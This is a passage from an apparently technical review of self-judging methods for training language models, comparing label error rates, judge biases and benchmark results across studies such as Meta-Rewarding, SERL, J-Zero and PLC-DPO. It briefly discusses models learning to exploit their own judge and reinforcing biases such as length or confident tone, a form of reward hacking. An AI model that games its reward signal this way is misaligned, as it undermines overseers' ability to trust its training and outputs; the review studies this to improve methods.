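In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) present SELF-JUDGE, which treats choosing between two answers as another instruction for a model to follow. They used supervised examples to teach a single model both to answer prompts and to compare answers. A copy of that model then trained on its own new answers, with the original model's comparisons as labels, so the method needed no separate reward model. They report that the method beat their baselines on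 preference benchmarks, and that letting the trained model pick the best of its own answers improved results further.

The supervised comparisons provide outside information about which answers are better, and the loop then applies that information to new answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' original study.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues also kept training the judge during the self-training rounds. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on judging examples built from human rankings. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and gave every answer 11 scores out of five, which the researchers averaged. Because the judge favoured long answers, they used the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred answer and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the rejected answer.

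The first two rounds also trained the model's judging. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compared the written judgements on that answer two at a time, in both orders, and decided which was more accurate. The best and worst judgements formed a preference pair for DPO.

The table gives win rates in percent on two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

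| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| Four more rounds, without judge training | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Four more rounds, with judge training | 39.4 | 29.1 |

Ordinary self-judging accounted for about 10 of the 14 points gained on AlpacaEval after the initial fine-tuning, and training the judge added the other four. On Arena-Hard, judge training added 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

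The labels behind these gains contained many errors. Wu and colleagues collected 170 pairs of answers from the original model on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The fine-tuned model agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of them before the first round and 57.4% after the fourth, counting ties as half. By that standard, its label error rate on ordinary pairs stayed above 40%.

The training pairs were easier to judge because each matched a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. When the researchers paired the model's highest- and lowest-scored answers out of seven, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.7% to 64.5% over the four rounds. With ties excluded, it rose from 73.5% to 79.3%. The gap between the two measures implies that about half the pairs were ties. Where there was a clear winner, the final error rate was about 21%, the same as that of Yuan and colleagues' model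 against human rankings. Labels on the tied pairs do little harm unless they share a bias, and the length rule removed one of the most likely biases.

The win rates overstate the effect of judge training. The model trained without it reached almost the same final agreement on these pairs, 64.4% including ties and 78.4% excluding them. Both the agreement figures and the win rates rely on GPT-4's judgments, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's preferences. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the rise did not last through the later rounds. Mathematics was among the categories that improved only slightly.

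The meta-judge also developed biases. After one round of training, it chose the judgement with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues say that these biases held back further improvement.

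### Rewarding consistent verdicts

The first judging examples in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* came from human rankings, although its abstract describes the approach as unsupervised. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, tested training without such examples. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with the earlier methods and with a new one, and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

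| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 |
| Self-rewarding, without judging examples | 51.3 |
| Meta-rewarding, without judging examples | 54.7 |
| SERL | 59.9 |

Without the judging examples, the model trained with the original self-rewarding method ended about a point below the starting model. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the result is far below the gains Yuan and colleagues reported.

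In SERL, the model writes four answers to a prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Each verdict also receives a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. A reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO then trains the model on both rewards.

Suppose answer A wins most of its comparisons and answer B loses most of its comparisons. Of the four verdicts comparing A with B, three favour A and one favours B. The three that favour A earn +1 and the one that favours B earns −1, so training makes the judge more likely to follow its own majority. This helps if the majority is usually right. But a judge that always preferred a confident tone would also be consistent, and the reward would strengthen that preference.

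Ou and colleagues dealt with two known biases. They swapped the order of the answers, which cancels out a preference for one position. To limit the effect of length, they based the reward only on comparisons between answers within about 20% of each other in length, and gave more credit when the shorter one won. Without the swaps, the judge came to favour the second answer and the win rate fell to 54.0%. Without the length rule, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 in the full method. Removing the judge's reward lowered the win rate to 54.5%.

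GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 62.8% of the time, and its stories 61.5% of the time. These are good results for a method that uses no outside labels, though the researchers used outside knowledge to choose which biases to correct. They report similar gains for Qwen3-1.7B, whereas Hiss and colleagues found that its base version judged correct maths solutions badly enough to harm training. Instruction tuning, 24 verdicts per prompt and the difference between the tasks could all help explain the better result.

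### Pairs whose order is known in advance

A training loop can also label answers without using the judge, if one answer is likely to be better because of how it was produced. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a larger and a smaller model. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs inside a training loop that generates its own tasks.

The system has three models. The Challenger writes tasks that are hard for the Solver, the Solver learns to write answers that the Judge scores highly, and the Judge trains on new preference pairs each round. The Challenger and Solver both start as Qwen3-4B-Base. The Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the loop relies on an external judge and is not strictly self-judging.

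The Judge trains on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the Solver's answer is labelled chosen and the Challenger's answer to the same task rejected, because only the Solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the second, the Challenger splits a task into smaller parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labelled chosen, and an answer the Solver wrote in a single attempt is labelled rejected.

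Chu and colleagues checked both assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, which compared the answers in both orders. Excluding ties, it agreed with 87.9% of the Solver–Challenger labels in the first round, but only about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. Claude preferred the combined answers 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, but the figure rose to 70% to 80% in later rounds.

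If the two kinds were equally common and equally likely to tie, about 45% of the first round's labels were wrong by Claude's standard. The error rate of such a rule can therefore change considerably during training.

The table gives average scores after training. The first column covers tasks with checkable answers and the second covers open-ended tasks.

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
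|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Judge kept frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained on Solver–Challenger pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Judge trained on combined-answer pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen reward model alone produced about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones, so most of the improvement came from a judge that had learned from outside preferences. Training the Judge mattered more in later rounds. With a frozen Judge, scores levelled off after about three rounds, while the full system kept improving through the tenth.

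A Judge trained only on the combined-answer pairs still beat the frozen Judge, even though most of the pairs' labels were wrong in the first three rounds. The Judge was already fairly good and took only eight training steps per round, so later, more accurate labels may have undone the early damage. A weak judge with no outside training might not recover.

### Self-judging in large models

Developers of large models use self-judging mainly for tasks that have no answer key. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. Its judgments were 87.0% accurate on the RewardBench benchmark, about the same as those of the best version of GPT-4o at the time, and voting over several verdicts raised this to 89.6%. The largest rise was on reasoning, from 84.3% to 89.2%. These accuracy figures do not measure how much the model's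 feedback improved its training.

In reviewing more recent practice, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes Kimi K2 as using a self-critique reward based on written criteria and comparisons between answers. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model, again with written criteria, replacing a separate model that outputs a score. The developers of these models did not report whether the judges' scores were calibrated, meaning whether answers given an 80% chance of being correct are correct about 80% of the time.

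Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, is a less direct case of self-judging. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, a language model gives feedback on answers and revises them, this feedback trains a reward model, and the reward model guides reinforcement learning. The feedback follows a fixed set of written principles, which are a form of outside information. It also affects reinforcement learning only through the separate reward model.

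Researchers often group self-judged training under "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF), a term that also covers larger models labelling answers for smaller ones. A good RLAIF result is evidence for self-judging only if the model in training labelled its own answers.

### Keeping the labels that the judge is sure of

One way to reduce label errors is to discard pairs that the judge labels inconsistently or with low confidence. This works well against random errors, but it can leave systematic ones in place.

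Suppose a judge labels each of 1,000 pairs of answers several times, and a filter keeps only the pairs on which all the verdicts agree. On 800 ordinary pairs, each verdict has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. On the other 200, the worse answer is much longer, and each verdict has a 90% chance of favouring it.

| Verdicts that must agree | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels, ordinary pairs | Wrong labels, long bad answers | Overall error rate |
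|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 580 | 240 | 180 | 42% |
| 2 | 394 | 72 | 162 | 37% |
| 5 | 134 | 2 | 118 | 47% |

Requiring two verdicts to agree cuts the error rate on ordinary pairs from 30% to 16%. But the filter removes few of the pairs with long bad answers, because the judge is consistently wrong about them. Requiring five verdicts to agree almost eliminates random errors, but the overall error rate is higher than with no filter, because nearly half of the remaining pairs contain a long bad answer, almost always as the chosen one.

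Requiring the judge to choose the same response in both orders removes pairs on which its verdict depends only on position, but not those on which it consistently favours a response for its length, tone or a familiar mistake. Making the judge commit to its own answer first, as Zhou did, can remove some of these remaining errors if the judge can solve the problem.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, used a more elaborate measure of confidence. A reward model ranks the answers and forms pairs, and a second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each pair has the right label. The estimator reads each pair ten times with different parts of its network randomly switched off. If $p_t$ is the probability on reading $t$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is, the uncertainty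 is

$$B=H\!\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_t p_t\right)-\frac{1}{10}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

Suppose five readings are 0.9 and five are 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each single reading has an entropy of 0.33. The uncertainty is the difference, 0.37, which makes the method less likely to select the pair. If all ten readings are the same, the uncertainty is zero, whether they are 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1, even though a reading of 0.1 means the estimator rates the label as very likely wrong. The formula measures only whether the readings agree, so it is a useful guide only when consistent readings are usually correct.

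Filtering pairs with the estimator helped. Without it, training Qwen2-7B on new pairs lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 87.1% on GSM8K and from 55.8% to 54.7% on MATH. With it, accuracy rose to 88.9% and 56.3%. Zephyr-7B's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.1% to 13.0% with the estimator and to 10.8% without it. A simpler filter, which chooses the pair with the largest difference in reward, produced labels of nearly the same quality. On test sets with known preferences, choosing pairs by confidence instead reduced the share of wrong labels by only about 3%.

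Wang, Zhou and colleagues also softened the labels on uncertain pairs, much as CREAM does. As printed, their formula puts at least half the weight on the reversed label of every pair, which would train the model in the wrong direction. The experiments presumably used a different weighting. Removing the softening lowered Zephyr's win rate by only 0.3 points.

None of these experiments tested a weak self-judge. The estimator started from the answering model's parameters, but both it and the reward model had been trained on existing labelled preferences, which for Zephyr covered about 61,000 prompts. An untrained judge's confidence may be a much less reliable sign that it is right.

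### Reading the preference from token probabilities

A written score can hide a preference that the model does have. If a judge gives two answers 4 out of 5, the pair has no winner, even if the model came close to giving one of them a 5. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, avoided this by asking whether an answer was suitable and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply. An answer's score is

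$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

In one of their examples, two short programs calculate Fibonacci numbers, but one wrongly returns 2 for the second number. The model scores the correct program 0.67 and the faulty one 0.35, so the correct program becomes the chosen answer. If the scores had been 0.67 and 0.58, a written reply would most likely have been "Yes" for both, but the probabilities would still have ranked the correct one higher.

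Garg and colleagues used RewardBench to compare this method with the five-point written scores of Yuan and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better answer received the higher score.

| Instruction-tuned model | Token probabilities | Written scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 71.5 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 59.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 76.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.1 | 17.4 |
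| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.1 | 31.9 |

The written scores look worse than guessing because they often tie, and a tie does not count as correct. In training, a tied pair would drop out, so an accuracy of 24% does not mean that 76% of the labels would be wrong. Token probabilities almost never tie, so their accuracy figures do imply label error rates, which range from 22% to 40% on this benchmark.

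The researchers then trained two models with DPO on their own answers to about 4,000 prompts. Llama-3.2 1B had been pretrained and then briefly fine-tuned on instructions, while Mistral 7B was already instruction-tuned. The table gives average scores across five benchmarks. For Mistral before DPO, it gives 50.8, the average of the five published scores, because the printed average of 53.5 doesn't match them.

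| Source of labels | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.8 | 50.8 |
| Own written scores | 5.9 | 48.0 |
| Own token probabilities | 13.2 | 54.4 |
| External reward model | 14.9 | 53.1 |

This is the only one of the three remedies that has been tested directly on a weak self-judge. Both models got worse when trained on their written scores and better when trained on their token probabilities. A model that seems too weak to judge may therefore have useful information that is missing from its written judgments. Hiss and colleagues similarly found that labels based on token entropy worked better than prompted comparisons.

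But nearly all of the small model's gain came from one set of easy multiple-choice science questions, where its score rose from 22.4% to 46.4%. On MMLU, another multiple-choice test, its score fell from 5.2% to 3.8%. Both MMLU scores are far below random guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. DPO may have taught it to answer in the right format more than to reason. Each result also comes from a single run with one round of training.

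The method is also sensitive to the judging prompt. Garg and colleagues used different prompts for chat, code, maths and safety, and selected the ones that worked best. Assigning the prompts to the wrong categories lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy from 77.7% to 58.4%. On maths, accuracy fell from 56.2%, which is only slightly better than chance, to 21.5%, so the model ranked the worse answer higher in most pairs. Choosing good prompts probably requires some labelled pairs, so the method uses a little outside information.

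Similar scores also failed in some of Song and colleagues' tests and late in Rentschler and Roberts's long training run. Token probabilities reduce the information lost in writing a verdict, but they don't stop the model from learning to exploit the judge.

Judges can also be overconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with a much larger external judge, whose probabilities they had adjusted using 1,024 labelled answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on random rewards raised it by less than a percentage point. The judge, which the researchers' company built, produced its probabilities with a specially trained output layer instead of using ordinary token probabilities. When a model of the same size used ordinary token probabilities, the average gap between confidence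 and accuracy was almost twice as large, even after the same adjustment.

This kind of adjustment changes the size of the scores but not which of two answers scores higher, so it cannot correct a DPO label, although it could help a filter decide which labels to keep. Even the adjusted judge was overconfident on problems that the small model usually failed. It gave those answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

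### Changing the loss

A third approach keeps all the pairs and changes how the model learns from them. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss applies the same error rate to every pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead estimates during training whether each label is correct, reversed or close to a tie.

They use the DPO margin as evidence. For each pair, they subtract the running average margin and divide by the running standard deviation, which gives a number $z$. A large positive $z$ means the model agrees with the label more strongly than usual, and a large negative $z$ suggests that it disagrees. In the simplest setting, with all adjustable constants equal, the weights for the three possibilities are in the ratio

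$$q_{\text{correct}}:q_{\text{reversed}}:q_{\text{tie}}=e^{z}:e^{-z}:e^{-|z|}$$

The first weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the second multiplies the same loss with the label reversed, and the third multiplies a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.

If $z$ is −2, the weights are about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, so the method trains the model almost entirely on the opposite label. If $z$ is 0, all three weights are one third, which the method treats as no evidence, so it uses ordinary DPO. Every run also starts with a period of ordinary DPO, because the margins contain little information until the model has learned something.

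Cho and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on an existing preference dataset with some labels reversed. They compared its answers to 80 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. A separate reward model rated the new method's answers higher 66.9% of the time with 5% of labels reversed, and 61.9% with 30% reversed. For ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, the figures were 55.6% and 56.9%. The new method also reached 66.9% with no labels reversed, so part of its advantage does not depend on the added errors.

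The method does not identify wrong labels very precisely. In a run with 20% of labels reversed, the average weight for "reversed" was 0.47 on the altered pairs and 0.20 on the others. Because $z$ measures each pair against the average, some correct labels will always look suspicious, even in a perfectly labelled dataset. This did little harm on two fairly clean datasets, where the method performed about as well as ordinary DPO.

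Cho and colleagues did not test the method on self-judged labels. It assumes that the model learns mostly correct preferences from the data as a whole and can then identify labels that contradict them. This is reasonable when errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, but it can fail badly when errors are systematic. Suppose a self-judge favours the longer answer in three quarters of the pairs. The model soon learns to prefer length, so labels that favour the longer answer look correct and those that favour the shorter one look reversed. The method then starts to train against the labels that look reversed, even where the shorter answer is better. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the model and its reference model share systematic errors, which is likely when the same model has supplied the labels.
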